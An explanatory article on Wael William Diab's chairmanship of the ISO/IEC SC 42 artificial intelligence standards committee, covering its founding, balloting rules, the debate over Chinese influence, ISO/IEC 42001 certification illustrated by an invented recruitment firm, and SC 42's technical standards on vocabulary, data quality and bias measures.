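# Wael William Diab and the international AI standards of ISO/IEC SC 42

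## Diab, the founding of SC 42 and the dispute over Chinese influence

Since 2017, Wael William Diab, a technology strategist from the American networking industry, has chaired the committee that writes international standards for artificial intelligence. The committee belongs jointly to the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), two Geneva organisations in which one national body represents each country. It is Subcommittee 42 (Artificial Intelligence) of JTC 1, the joint committee that ISO and IEC run for information technology. Its full name is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, but most people call it SC 42.

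A standard here is an agreed document that sets out terms, methods or requirements, and following it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it. Diab argues that voluntary standards can make AI trustworthy enough for wide adoption and give governments something to build on, if regulators, lawyers, ethicists and users help engineers write them. He said this in an interview with the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), the national standards body of the United States, published as *Speaking the Same AI Language Starts with Standardization* (2022). He also argued that standards that include requirements from many countries and industries reduce fragmentation, which lowers the cost of building systems and showing that they comply.

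Diab came to AI from networking, including Ethernet. Credo AI's *Wael Diab*, a biographical note, lists degrees in electrical engineering and economics from Stanford, an MBA from Wharton and more than 885 patents. Quality Digest's *Wael William Diab* reports more than 25 years with Silicon Valley companies. These included Cisco and Broadcom, according to the Industrial Internet Consortium, an industry group for connected machinery that he served as secretary. He was working for Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, by the time SC 42 was founded.

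### The founding

JTC 1 created SC 42 at its plenary meeting in Vladivostok on 2–6 October 2017 (ISO/IEC JTC 1, 2017). The text of the decision, Resolution 12, is reproduced in a paper that IEC (2017) sent to its management board for ratification. Eighteen national bodies, including those of China, Russia and the United States, approved the resolution unanimously. They gave the committee's secretariat to the United States and the chair to Diab. They also noted that China had offered to host the first meeting and was interested in a vice-chair's post. The attached justification already contains much of what Diab has argued since, namely that regulators were taking an interest in AI and that society would not widely accept the technology without new standards.

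The management boards of both ISO and IEC must approve a new subcommittee, and for SC 42 this took longer than the vote in Vladivostok. JTC 1 had recommended that SC 42 work on foundational standards, computational methods, trustworthiness and "societal concerns". IEC accepted the list, but ISO's board excluded the last item. At its first meeting, in Beijing on 18–20 April 2018, SC 42 asked for the item to be restored. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1 (2024), SC 42's members conceded that the phrase is very broad and covers matters both inside and outside the remit of an information technology committee, and they sent ISO a paper explaining what they meant by it. ISO's board then agreed to include the item. The two boards completed the ratification in May 2018, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *SC 42 Business Plan 2025* (2025), and that month SC 42 took over an older programme of work on big data.

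### How a standard is made

The rules are in the ISO/IEC Directives, which ISO/IEC (2026) reissued this year as the first single set of procedures for both organisations. A project begins with a proposal, for instance from a national body, on which the committee's full members (P-members) must vote. Observers (O-members) may attend and comment. Two-thirds of the full members voting must approve the proposal, and in a committee of SC 42's size at least five of those in favour must also promise experts, so that a popular proposal does not pass without people to do the work.

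A working group then drafts the text. National bodies appoint its experts, who serve in a personal capacity, and a project editor updates the document on the group's instructions. Once the group agrees on a draft, the whole committee comments on it, normally for eight weeks and often more than once, and someone has to answer every comment. Every national body may then vote on the enquiry draft, whether or not it belongs to SC 42. The draft passes if two thirds of the votes from full members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are against. Abstentions and negative votes without technical reasons do not count. If the text still needs technical changes, a final draft goes to a six-week vote under the same thresholds, after which nobody may alter the substance. ISO and IEC cancel projects that have not reached this final stage within 36 months, with one possible extension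 of up to a year.

The full route leads to an International Standard. For a subject that is still developing, the committee can instead publish a Technical Specification, which may contain requirements but needs only one ballot, with a two-thirds majority. A Technical Report is a survey or a rationale and needs only a simple majority. Anyone who wants to hold a company to a document has to check which kind it is. An auditor can check requirements, which the drafters mark with "shall", but no one can certify a company against guidance, which they mark with "should". A Technical Report is not allowed to contain either.

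Diab's formal powers in this process are narrow. A chair has no vote, must act "in a purely international capacity", and may not sit as a delegate of any country. Yet the chair decides when a draft is ready to leave the committee for the enquiry vote, based on whether there is consensus. Consensus means that no important part of the interests concerned keeps up its opposition on a substantial issue; it does not require unanimity. The Directives leave this judgement entirely to the committee's leadership. Those who lose can appeal, and two full members who object to the next step can force a discussion at a meeting. A chair can therefore affect how fast a text moves and which objections delay it, but the working group and its editor are responsible for the wording. For example, the editor of the terminology standard was Wei Wei and the editor of the risk management standard was Peter Deussen,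 both of Germany.

ISO lists Diab's term as ending at the end of 2027 and names no successor. The Directives allow one person to chair the same committee for at most nine years. ISO is due to ask the American secretariat about the next chair at the end of 2026, twelve months before the term ends.

### Liaisons, joint groups and growth

Much of SC 42's work depends on other committees and organisations, which take part through liaisons. These give an outside body access to documents and meetings but no vote. A "category A" liaison works with the whole committee and can send experts to working groups, propose new projects and comment on drafts. The committee has to treat the liaison's comments like those of a country. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications), the engineers' association IEEE, the OECD, Consumers International and the European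 Trade Union Confederation all have this status. A "category C" liaison, such as the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, takes part in a single working group. Within ISO and IEC, SC 42 has an especially close liaison with SC 27, the JTC 1 subcommittee for information security and privacy.

When two committees need to share responsibility for a text, they set up a joint working group. SC 42 has created seven. The first, on the governance of AI by organisations, has finished its work. The others cover software testing, health informatics, functional safety (whether equipment stays safe when something fails), natural language processing, conformity assessment and financial services. One committee runs the administration, but all the committees involved must reach consensus on the draft before it goes to enquiry. If one belongs to ISO and the other to IEC, both organisations then vote on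 the text. This makes joint work slow, but it also means that an AI document on functional safety, for example, cannot go ahead unless the functional safety committee accepts it.

SC 42 started with two projects, one on concepts and terminology and one on a framework for machine-learning systems. A December 2017 blog post, Shape of Code's *ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42 Artificial intelligence*, put the number of founding member countries at seven, with China not yet among them; Diab himself speaks of just under a dozen national bodies at the start. An early ITU list has 22 full members and 14 observers. The total had reached 52 by December 2022 and 75 by September 2025, when 49 were full members and over a third were from developing countries. By then SC 42 had published 40 documents and had 61 projects under way, 17 of them new that year, with more than 800 experts and more than 85 liaisons. No equally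 complete count has appeared in 2026, though ISO now lists 26 category A liaisons, compared with 23 in the September 2025 plan. These figures measure the committee's activity, not how many companies use its publications.

### The ecosystem approach

In ANSI's *National Experts Sought for New Standards Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (January 2018), Diab called SC 42 the first committee of its kind to look at "the full AI IT ecosystem". He has continued to use the word, and the committee's business plans, which the chair is responsible for carrying out, describe an "ecosystem approach" that starts from the context in which people will use a technology. The committee looks at what the technology can do and what businesses, regulators, policymakers and ethicists want from it across a wide range of applications, then turns those wants into technical requirements. It publishes horizontal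 standards, which apply to every sector, so that committees for health, finance or transport can build on them with their own expertise.

SC 42 works this way because, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1, people now discover uses for AI, prove the business case and write the standards all at once, so there is no settled product to standardise afterwards. SC 42 therefore collects evidence about uses directly. It has published more than 185 use cases, using a template adapted to include ethical information, and it runs a free workshop series twice a year at which outsiders can say what is missing. As an example of the last step in this approach, the joint group on health is checking whether SC 42's current projects need healthcare-specific requirements, and it plans a separate risk framework for health software that does not count as a medical device.

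The approach depends on its middle step, translating an ethical or regulatory expectation into something an engineer can build and test. The published descriptions of the approach identify the inputs and outputs but offer no method for resolving disagreements about the expectation itself, so these have to be settled through the usual comments and ballots. Diab's answer is to broaden participation. He told ANSI that 35 countries voted in the enquiry ballot on the terminology standard and that the participants included academics, regulators, ethicists and lawyers. His description does not indicate how much influence each of them had.

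### Huawei, China and the rules

The most pointed doubt about SC 42's neutrality concerns the ties between its chair, Diab, and Huawei. Three months after the Vladivostok resolution, ANSI introduced him as "senior director at Huawei". Digital Engineering gave him the same title in a report on the Industrial Internet Consortium's leadership, and he used it himself in *Building the IIoT Ecosystem and IIAF*, a set of slides for that consortium. He later became a vice president at Futurewei, in charge of strategy and standardisation for AI and the internet of things. Futurewei is Huawei's American arm, and *Tao Zhang*, IEEE's biography of another of its directors, identifies it as "Huawei USA".

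He was nonetheless the American candidate. Under the Directives, a subcommittee's secretariat nominates its chair, and SC 42's secretariat has been American from the start. Both JTC 1 and ITU list Diab under the United States. The Directives' clause on chairs requires neutrality with respect to national positions but has no similar requirement about employers, although a chair's employer may well have more at stake in a technical standard than the chair's country does.

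Ding, Triolo and Sacks (2018) interpreted the appointment differently in *Chinese Interests Take a Big Seat at the AI Governance Table*. People familiar with the process had told them that the secretariat was "hotly contested". After it went to ANSI, they wrote, the choice of Beijing for the first meeting and of a Huawei director as chair was a "consolation of sorts" to China. Resolution 12 supports this only in part. China did offer to host the meeting and got it. But China had expressed interest in the post of vice-chair, and JTC 1's 2024 lists of current and former officers contain no vice-chair. There may still have been an informal bargain, which a resolution would be unlikely to record, and Diab's employer may have made him easier for Beijing to accept. The documents show only that the United States got both the secretariat and the chair.

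Ding and his co-authors worried more about China's wider influence on standards than about one appointment. China's 2017 AI plan aimed at world leadership by 2030 and treated standards as a means to it. The government's standards institute, CESI, brought a large delegation to the Beijing meeting, with staff from Huawei, Tencent, SenseTime and iFlytek, and one CESI official became head of the study group on computational approaches. Ding and his co-authors feared that if Chinese officials shaped standards on ethical and social questions, policy would shift towards government-driven technical organisations and away from the independent civil society groups that inform the debate in North America and Europe. They thought SC 42's broad scope made this more likely.

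The broad scope, however, predated the Beijing meeting. JTC 1's list had included societal concerns since Vladivostok, and American and European votes had supported it. Ding and his co-authors regretted that civil society groups were absent from the Chinese discussions, including the Partnership on AI, an association of companies and non-profits. SC 42 decided in Beijing to approach the Partnership and made it a liaison in October 2019. This partly addresses their concern, because a liaison can comment and propose but cannot vote.

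China's formal role in the committee has stayed small. In November 2024 it held one of the thirteen posts as convenor (head) of a working group or joint working group, again for computational approaches. People from ten other countries held the remaining twelve, including two each from Britain and Japan.

Sheehan and Feldgoise (2023) give a general reply to such fears in *What Washington Gets Wrong About China and Technical Standards*. They argue that anyone who wants to force a bad standard on the world has to get it passed and then get it used. Consensus and ballots make it hard to pass, and companies can ignore a voluntary standard that does not suit them. In SC 42, for example, if only the 49 full members vote on an enquiry draft and none abstains, approval takes 37 votes, because 13 votes against would exceed the permitted quarter. China has one of those votes, however many experts it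 sends.

Sheehan and Feldgoise also looked at how often manipulation happens. Of fifteen American private-sector organisations that answered a government request for information in 2021, one described a case of undue Chinese influence and two more said the concern existed. They call their conclusion tentative, since companies with business in China had reason to keep quiet. They mention a press report that Chinese participants in two meetings on telecommunications standards had instructions to vote for Huawei's proposal. They also concede that whoever writes a strong early draft often has an outsized effect on the final text, and that the Chinese government pays for such drafts. Ballots offer little protection against this influence because they come after the drafting.

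Their second safeguard is that companies are free to ignore a standard, but companies lose some of that freedom whenever a government builds on SC 42's work, as Diab wants governments to do. Sheehan and Feldgoise acknowledge that the European Union and China sometimes write standards into regulation. The more governments build on SC 42's work, the more it matters who drafted its standards.

The best evidence on Chinese influence is Exovera's *A New "Great Game"?* (2022), a study that the US Congress ordered through NIST, the national standards agency. Exovera belongs to an American defence contractor and has no obvious motive to play down Chinese influence. It found that 5 of SC 42's 32 projects in progress had a Chinese editor, one of them jointly with an American, and concluded that China was not particularly influential on AI in ISO. Three of the five projects were in the only working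 group that China led. At ITU, by contrast, 19 of the 28 AI projects begun between 2017 and 2020 had Chinese editors or supporters. China had the same ambitions in both organisations but got much further at ITU, which suggests that the rules and competition inside a body matter a good deal.

The one clear case of Huawei shaping an SC 42 document is ISO/IEC 20546, the big data vocabulary. Huawei led the project, according to a CESI white paper that Exovera cites. A vocabulary influences later standards because they inherit its definitions. But the project began in 2015, two years before SC 42 existed, and the committee took it over with the rest of the big data programme. Editorships show who drafted a standard but are only an indirect measure of influence, and Exovera itself wrote that it remains mostly unknown whether standards for emerging technologies favour Chinese interests. Finding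 out would require comparing successive drafts, and SC 42 keeps its working documents behind a login.

Chinese interest in international AI standards has become more organised. At a meeting CESI held in Beijing on 8 April 2026, more than 30 senior figures from companies, research institutes and three government ministries or agencies discussed these standards, and Huawei reported on SC 42. SESEC, which follows Chinese standardisation for European readers, says in *SAC/SC42 (Artificial Intelligence) April Updates* (2026) that the motive is commercial, because Chinese AI companies are expanding abroad and encountering standards they do not meet. SC 42's work has also influenced China's first national framework for grading how well organisations manage AI risk, published in October 2025, which draws on the committee's guidance on the subject, ISO/IEC 23894. The framework is voluntary, but CESI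 has announced pilot assessments in software, finance and defence, and SESEC expects compliance to become a practical condition for doing business in those sectors.

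## ISO/IEC 42001 and the certification of AI management

ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles, processes and reviews by which an organisation directs its development or use of AI. An organisation of any size that provides or uses AI products or services can apply the standard, then hire an outside auditor to certify that it meets the requirements. SC 42 set up an advisory group on such a standard in 2019, and its working group on foundational standards drafted the text. The final eight-week ballot ran from 6 October to 1 December 2023 (ISO/IEC, 2023), and the standard came out later that month.

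When ISO/IEC 42001 was released, Diab said it would "enable certification, increase consumer confidence in AI systems" and lead to broad responsible adoption, according to ANSI's *ISO Publishes Thought Leadership Feature* (2024). In a longer version of the statement, in PHCPPros' *New Standard Now Available for Purchase via ANSI Webstore*, he added that the standard adapts a "proven management systems approach". Companies began to obtain certificates within a year. Whether a certificate gives consumers reason to trust an AI system depends on what the auditor examines.

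### How the standard works

ISO's management system standards share the same clause numbers, titles and core text, so a company that already follows ISO 9001 for quality or ISO/IEC 27001 for information security will recognise most of ISO/IEC 42001. The requirements run from clause 4 to clause 10 and follow the plan-do-check-act cycle. To plan, the organisation determines its context and scope (clause 4), secures top management's commitment (5), assesses risks and sets objectives (6), and provides people, training and documents (7). It then runs its AI systems according to the plan (8), checks the results through monitoring, internal audits and management reviews (9), and corrects what went wrong (10).

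The parts specific to AI, mostly in clause 6 and the annexes, are a risk assessment, an AI system impact assessment and a list of 38 controls. A control is any measure that maintains or changes a risk. ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2023), the text of the standard, states that controls may not always have the intended effect.

How much of this is new to a company depends on what it already does. TVS Supply Chain Solutions, a British logistics firm that built an AI assistant for its staff, compared the requirements with its existing management systems for information security, quality and other matters. Reyero Lobo, Johnson and colleagues (2025) report in *TVS Sidekick* that the firm needed to concentrate on AI risks, monitoring and continual improvement. Its existing systems gave it a base for leadership, roles, training and documents.

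Four other documents accompany ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42006 (July 2025) sets requirements for the companies that issue certificates. The other three give guidance: ISO/IEC 38507 on governance, ISO/IEC 23894 on risk management and ISO/IEC 42005 (May 2025) on impact assessment.

### A hiring firm prepares for certification

Suppose a recruitment agency called Marlow Staffing receives 200,000 job applications a year. (The firm and its figures are invented.) Marlow bought an AI model from a supplier, tuned it on ten years of its own hiring records and now uses it to score every application. Recruiters read only the highest-scoring applications. A large client has asked Marlow for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate.

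Marlow starts with clause 4. It records the screening system's purpose and its own two roles, as a user of another company's model and as a developer, because it tunes that model. It lists the people and bodies with a stake in the system, including applicants, clients and the employment regulator, and decides which of their requirements the management system will address. Marlow then sets the scope, which the standard lets each organisation determine for itself. It includes applicant screening and leaves out a chatbot that answers clients' questions. The auditor will see a written scope statement and the analysis behind it. A client should read the scope too, since the certificate will not cover the chatbot.

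Clause 5 requires top management to adopt an AI policy that commits Marlow to meeting applicable requirements and improving the management system. Top management must also assign someone to report on the system's performance. ISO/IEC 38507 is for members of the board, where there is one above top management. SC 42 wrote it with the JTC 1 subcommittee on IT governance, and *Enhancing Trust Through Standards* (Sankaran, 2025) describes it as clarifying oversight roles and responsibilities. ISO/IEC 42001 refers to it on what to consider in an AI policy and how much risk to accept. Marlow's board has to decide whether software may in effect reject people whose applications nobody has read. It agrees, on condition that recruiters review a random sample of low-scoring applications every week. The auditor will ask for the signed policy and the list of responsibilities. The board's minutes are useful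 supporting evidence, but ISO/IEC 38507 does not require Marlow to produce them.

Marlow then begins the risk assessment by writing criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks. Next, it identifies risks, considers their consequences for itself, for individuals and for society, estimates how likely they are, and ranks them against the criteria. The method has to give "consistent, valid and comparable results" when Marlow repeats it. ISO/IEC 23894 offers advice on doing this. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026) explains that it adapts ISO 31000, the general standard on risk management, to AI. Marlow's team discovers that the model gives low scores to people with gaps in their employment, which puts parents returning to work at a disadvantage. Under Marlow's criteria, this risk is unacceptable without treatment. The auditor will see the criteria, the description of the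 method and the register of risks, and can check whether the team scored similar risks similarly.

The impact assessment covers the system's effects on people, whereas a risk assessment can easily be limited to the firm's own worries, such as lawsuits and lost clients. Marlow must have a process for determining how the system's deployment, intended use and foreseeable misuse could affect individuals, groups and societies. A client might misuse the system, for example, by asking for the scores and using them to decide which hires to promote, although nobody has tested the model for that. ISO/IEC 42005 gives guidance on identifying, evaluating and documenting such effects over the system's whole life. Marlow can use the results in its risk assessment. The auditor will look for the documented process and for a report on the screening system prepared according to that process.

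Marlow now chooses its controls. Annex A of the standard lists 38, which the headings of the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023), group into nine areas. Marlow might collect the following evidence for these areas.

| Area | Controls | Evidence in Marlow's files |
|---|---|---|
| Policies | 3 | The AI policy and the dates of its reviews |
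| Internal organisation | 2 | A named owner for the model and a channel for staff concerns |
| Resources | 5 | An inventory of data, tools, computers and staff |
| Impact assessment | 4 | The process and the reports on applicants and society |
| System life cycle | 9 | Specifications, test results, monitoring records and event logs |
| Data | 5 | The origin, quality and preparation of the hiring records |
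| Information for interested parties | 4 | Instructions for users and a plan for reporting incidents |
| Use of AI systems | 3 | Rules on what recruiters and clients may use scores for |
| Suppliers and customers | 3 | Contracts that divide responsibilities |

Marlow does not have to adopt all 38 controls in Annex A. It works out which controls it needs to treat its risks, compares them with the annex to make sure it has missed nothing, and adds others if necessary. To deal with the employment gaps, for example, it removes dates of employment from the data, retunes the model and tests it again before release. It lists the necessary controls in a statement of applicability and justifies each inclusion and exclusion. An authorized manager must then approve the treatment plan and accept any remaining risk. The statement of applicability is probably the most useful document for the auditor, because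 it lists what Marlow says it does, and each item should have left records.

Once the system is running under clauses 7 and 8, those records accumulate, showing who attended training, what the tests found and which model version scored which applicant. Clause 9 requires Marlow to audit itself, so it picks a finance employee who has had no part in screening. She checks six months of the weekly reviews that the board ordered and finds that recruiters skipped 7 of the 26. Clause 10 requires Marlow to deal with the cause as well as the missed reviews. The recruiters had skipped them in busy weeks, so Marlow reserves time for the reviews and holds back new shortlists until someone has done them. Top management discusses the findings at its own review. The auditor will see the internal audit report, the record of the correction and the minutes, and can check whether recruiters have skipped any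 reviews since.

### The outside audit

Private certification bodies, not ISO, inspect companies and award certificates, as the American think tank CEPA points out. Marlow hires one, which audits it in two stages. The auditors first read the documents to see whether Marlow is ready. They then visit, interview staff and sample records to find out whether people do what the documents describe.

Marlow excluded the control on data provenance from its statement of applicability because the supplier built the model. The auditors notice that Marlow tuned the model on its own hiring records, so it should know where those came from. This is a nonconformity, and Marlow has to correct it before the certificate is issued. A certificate typically lasts three years, and the auditors return every year for a smaller surveillance audit.

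ISO/IEC 42006 is meant to ensure that these auditors understand the AI management systems they audit. It adds to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. According to ISO (2025), auditors need specialised knowledge because AI raises particular problems of ethics, data quality, risk and transparency. The standard, *Requirements for bodies providing audit and certification of artificial intelligence management systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025), covers topics including technical competence, conflicts of interest, the calculation of audit time and the suspension of certificates. These requirements apply to Marlow's certification body, not to Marlow itself. An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks the certification body, so Marlow's client should ask for an accredited certificate.

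Tesseract Academy's *ISO 42001 assurance gap* points out that certification bodies could issue certificates for 19 months before ISO/IEC 42006 existed. The general rules for certification bodies already applied, and some of the early certificates were accredited, so Tesseract Academy goes too far in describing them as certificates with no scheme behind them. But nobody had yet agreed on what an auditor of AI management needed to know. BSI (2025), the British standards body, presented the new standard as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. BSI sells certification itself, so it gains if customers avoid cheaper and less careful competitors, but the customers gain too.

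More certification bodies have gained accreditation. UKAS, the British accreditation service, accredited BSI for ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2026, and Bureau Veritas' *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) announced in July that the company had accreditation from Accredia, Italy's accreditation body.

### Who has a certificate

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, was among the first large companies to obtain a certificate. In November 2024 it announced an accredited one for four services, including Bedrock, through which customers use AI models from several developers, and a year later it passed its first surveillance audit with no findings. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, obtained its certificate in January 2025, according to AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)*, which also lists the software company UiPath and Changi Airport in Singapore. AWS had announced its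 certificate two months before Anthropic, although the handbook calls Anthropic's the first. Microsoft has a certificate that covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and plans to extend it to GitHub Copilot and other products, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*. Explore Agentic's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023* adds the consultancy BCG and the security company CrowdStrike, and notes that IBM's certificate covers only its Granite models. As with Marlow's chatbot, a listed company's certificate may not cover all its AI.

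Some of the certified organisations also sell advice on AI governance. KPMG's Australian firm has a certificate, and KPMG Canada (2026) announced its own in August. The Canadian firm's head of trusted AI said that boards and regulators increasingly ask how companies govern AI, and that certification had given KPMG practical experience to share with clients who face the same questions. This is a sensible reason for a consultancy to seek a certificate, but it is weak evidence of demand among companies that don't sell such advice.

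Nobody knows exactly how many ISO/IEC 42001 certificates exist. NovelVista, a training company, cites industry estimates of about 350 certified organisations by mid-2026 and says that ISO keeps no consolidated global count. Other unofficial figures conflict: AI Era says the total passed 100 within 18 months of the standard's publication, by mid-2025, while Explore Agentic dates the first 100 to early 2026. ISO's annual survey of certificates for 2024 covered 16 standards but not ISO/IEC 42001. Global STD's *ISO Survey 2024* (2025) reports that the survey found 96,709 valid certificates for the much older ISO/IEC 27001. Even if the estimate of 350 is too low by half, certified AI management is still rare by comparison.

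It is also hard to check whether a particular supplier has a certificate. Tesseract Academy collected 9,278 records from the UKAS register and found no mention of ISO/IEC 42001, nine months after BSI announced its accreditation. The international database, IAF CertSearch, does not let users list certificates by the body that issued them. Consumers have little reason for the confidence Diab predicted if outsiders cannot easily verify certificates.

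These figures count certificates and do not measure what certification changes. The TVS case study measures how much employees used the assistant, but does not compare the company with firms that did not apply the standard. The wider research on accountability has the same weakness. Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *LAAF*, reviewed 122 studies of accountability for applications of large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. They found that researchers had argued for most of the proposed mechanisms without measuring them, and that there were no shared measures of accountability for comparing the mechanisms. To learn whether certification works, researchers would have to follow certified firms and similar uncertified ones over several years and compare, say, how often their systems wrongly reject qualified applicants.

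### What a certificate proves

ANSI's *ISO/IEC 42001 AI Management Systems* states that the standard does not certify products or services. Dhiman likewise writes that it governs an organisation's processes and leaves the definition of high or unacceptable risk to context, contracts and the law. Critics object that the public will mistake a certificate for evidence that a company's AI is safe or fair.

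Marlow wrote its own risk criteria, chose its controls and accepted the risk that remained. Suppose the retuned model still passes 30% of men but only 24% of women on to a recruiter, and management has judged this acceptable. A competitor might tolerate a difference of one percentage point at most. If both firms follow their own procedures and keep proper records, both can hold the same certificate. Marlow's policy must commit it to meeting applicable requirements, so an auditor could object if the firm had never considered discrimination law. But the auditor examines how Marlow deals with the law and does not rule on whether the model breaks it.

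Companies also decide for themselves what to monitor. TVS began with the number of messages and users, response times and session length. Reyero Lobo and colleagues call these a starting point for measuring performance and safety, which is reasonable for a new product. However, all of these figures could look excellent even if the assistant gave employees wrong answers.

Defenders of the standard reply that a standard for whole organisations can deliver auditable processes but not a single limit on errors, because no one limit would make sense for both an airport and a software company. IAF (2024), the association of accreditation bodies, presents accredited certification as a way to harmonise AI governance, though its members earn their income from accreditation. A stronger argument for the standard is that AI systems keep changing after they are tested. Chaturvedi and colleagues observe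 that suppliers update models and users alter the data and instructions around them, so the system an inspector examines may not be the one that runs a week later. If Marlow retunes its model in May, a fairness test from March no longer describes it. A management system should require Marlow to test again, and an auditor can check whether it did.

This is a good defence of the standard's design, and it explains why a certificate is useful to Marlow's client. The client learns that someone is responsible for the model, that Marlow looks for problems and that an outsider has checked the records. It can also ask for the scope, the statement of applicability and the risk criteria, and judge whether Marlow accepts too much risk. A rejected applicant is in a much worse position, because the standard requires Marlow to make its controls available to interested parties only "as appropriate", and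 the certificate does not show how often the model is wrong. Diab's prediction that the standard would enable certification has come true, but a certificate is not enough to support his claim about consumer confidence in AI systems.

The distinction matters more when governments attach legal consequences to the standard. Sankaran complains that voluntary ISO standards are weak because nobody enforces them, and recommends mandatory risk audits. Colorado's original AI Act, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for an affirmative defence, a ground on which an accused company can avoid liability. Such a defence would reward a company for managing its risks, even if its AI system had done harm.

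SC 42 has begun to address the certification of AI systems as well as management systems. Its joint group on conformity assessment deals with certification schemes for AI systems, and its work programme includes a high-level framework for them, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1. Certification bodies can also use ISO/IEC 42006 as part of schemes for AI products and services. To certify Marlow's model itself, an assessor would need requirements that apply to the model, such as a limit on its errors, and an agreed way to test whether it meets them.

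## The technical standards on vocabulary, data, bias, robustness, safety and testing

SC 42 has published documents on most of the subjects that a test of an AI system would involve. They help engineers define, measure and record things, and auditors can compare those records with the documents. None of the documents below sets a pass mark that every system must reach. For each draft, the table gives the date of the committee's report on its stage.

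| Subject | Document | Kind | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | ISO/IEC 22989 | International Standard | Published 2022; amendment on generative AI in draft |
| Machine learning systems | ISO/IEC 23053 | International Standard | Published 2022 |
| Data quality | ISO/IEC 5259, parts 1–5 | International Standards | Published 2024–2025 |
| Life cycle | ISO/IEC 5338 | International Standard | Published 2023 |
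| Bias | TR 24027 | Technical Report | Published 2021 |
| Bias | TS 12791 | Technical Specification | Published 2024 |
| Ethics | TR 24368 | Technical Report | Published 2022 |
| Robustness | TR 24029-1 | Technical Report | Published 2021 |
| Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029-2 | International Standard | Published 2023 |
| Robustness | ISO/IEC 24029-3 | International Standard | In draft, October 2024 |
| Functional safety | TR 5469 | Technical Report | Published 2024 |
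| Functional safety | TS 22440, parts 1–3 | Technical Specifications | In draft, September 2025 |
| Controllability | TS 8200 | Technical Specification | Published 2024 |
| Testing | ISO/IEC 42119 | Series of several kinds | In development, September 2025 |
| Use cases | TR 24030 | Technical Report | Second edition 2024 |
| Environment | TR 20226 | Technical Report | Published 2025 |

### A common language

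Diab argues for a shared vocabulary because engineers now have to work with the people who will use and regulate their systems. He told ANSI that misunderstandings happen "even between technologists of different areas", so a common language matters even more when lawyers and regulators are involved.

A lawyer, for example, is likely to hear the word "bias" as an accusation of discrimination, whereas a statistician may think of a consistent gap between an estimate and the true value. An engineer knows that a classifier needs bias, because one that treated all inputs alike would give them all the same label. No working classifier could meet a contract that ruled out all bias. ISO/IEC's *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (TR 24027, 2021) therefore defines bias neutrally, as a systematic difference in treatment, and uses "unwanted bias" for the kind that nobody intended.

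ISO/IEC 22989 defines the basic terms of AI. ISO/IEC (2022) intends it for people writing other standards and for communication among "diverse, interested parties". ISO/IEC 23053 describes the parts of a machine learning system, including the task, the data, the model and the steps from collecting data to running the finished system. A buyer and a supplier can use it to agree on whether a fault lies in the model or in how the data was prepared.

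However, SC 42 has had trouble with its own terms. Filip's *WG 3 Convenor Closing Report* (2024) lists coordination problems between the committee's projects. His working group, which deals with trustworthiness, was writing about "oversight" while another was writing about "human-machine teaming". The groups also had to coordinate their use of "explainability", "interpretability" and "transparency". This supports Diab's view that AI needs a common language, but suggests that publishing a vocabulary is not enough to create that language.

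### Data quality and the life cycle

The ISO/IEC 5259 series has one part each on concepts, measures, management requirements, processes and governance. An engineer can use the second part, for example, to measure how complete and accurate a set of hiring records is and compare the results for men and women. The series defines data quality as the degree to which data meet the organisation's own requirements in a particular context so, as with Marlow's risk criteria, an auditor can check only whether the company met the requirements it set for itself.

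ISO/IEC 5338 describes the processes in an AI system's life, from the first idea to disposal. It gives auditors a list of stages at which to look for records. Disposal matters because investigators may later need a switched-off system's data and documents.

### Bias

TR 24027 describes how unwanted bias gets into a system and how to measure it. One of its examples is a program that favours applicants with years of continuous service and so disadvantages carers returning to work, as Marlow's model did. Deleting gender from the data may not help, because other details, such as a person's occupation or title, can reveal it.

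Suppose an employer tests a hiring model on 100 men and 100 women. Fifty of the men are qualified, and the model selects 40 men, 35 of whom are qualified. Thirty of the women are qualified, and the model selects 24 women, 21 of whom are qualified. TR 24027 defines four measures that apply to this case.

| Measure | What must be equal | Men | Women | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Share of all applicants selected | 40/100 = 40% | 24/100 = 24% | No |
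| Equality of opportunity | Share of qualified applicants selected | 35/50 = 70% | 21/30 = 70% | Yes |
| Predictive equality | Share of unqualified applicants selected | 5/50 = 10% | 3/70 = 4.3% | No |
| Equalized odds | Both of the two shares above | 70% and 10% | 70% and 4.3% | No |

A rejected woman could correctly point out that men are far more likely to be selected, and the employer could correctly reply that qualified women have the same chance as qualified men.

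Even a perfect model would fail demographic parity. It would select all 50 qualified men and all 30 qualified women, which satisfies every other measure but widens the gap between the selection rates from 16 to 20 percentage points. Let T be the share of qualified applicants whom the model selects and F the share of unqualified applicants it selects. Equalized odds requires T and F to be the same for both sexes. The model then selects 0.5T + 0.5F of the men and 0.3T + 0.7F of the women, a difference of 0.2(T − F). Demographic parity requires this difference to be zero, so T must equal F. Qualified applicants would then be no more likely to be selected than unqualified ones.

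The employer therefore has to choose a measure, and the right choice depends on facts outside the model's results. If the test of who is qualified is sound, equality of opportunity is sensible. But if "qualified" means that past managers gave similar people good ratings, and those managers underrated women, more than 30 of the women may be qualified and the equal 70% is misleading. Demographic parity does not depend on those ratings, but the employer could achieve it by selecting another 16 women at random, which would do little for the qualified women it had overlooked.

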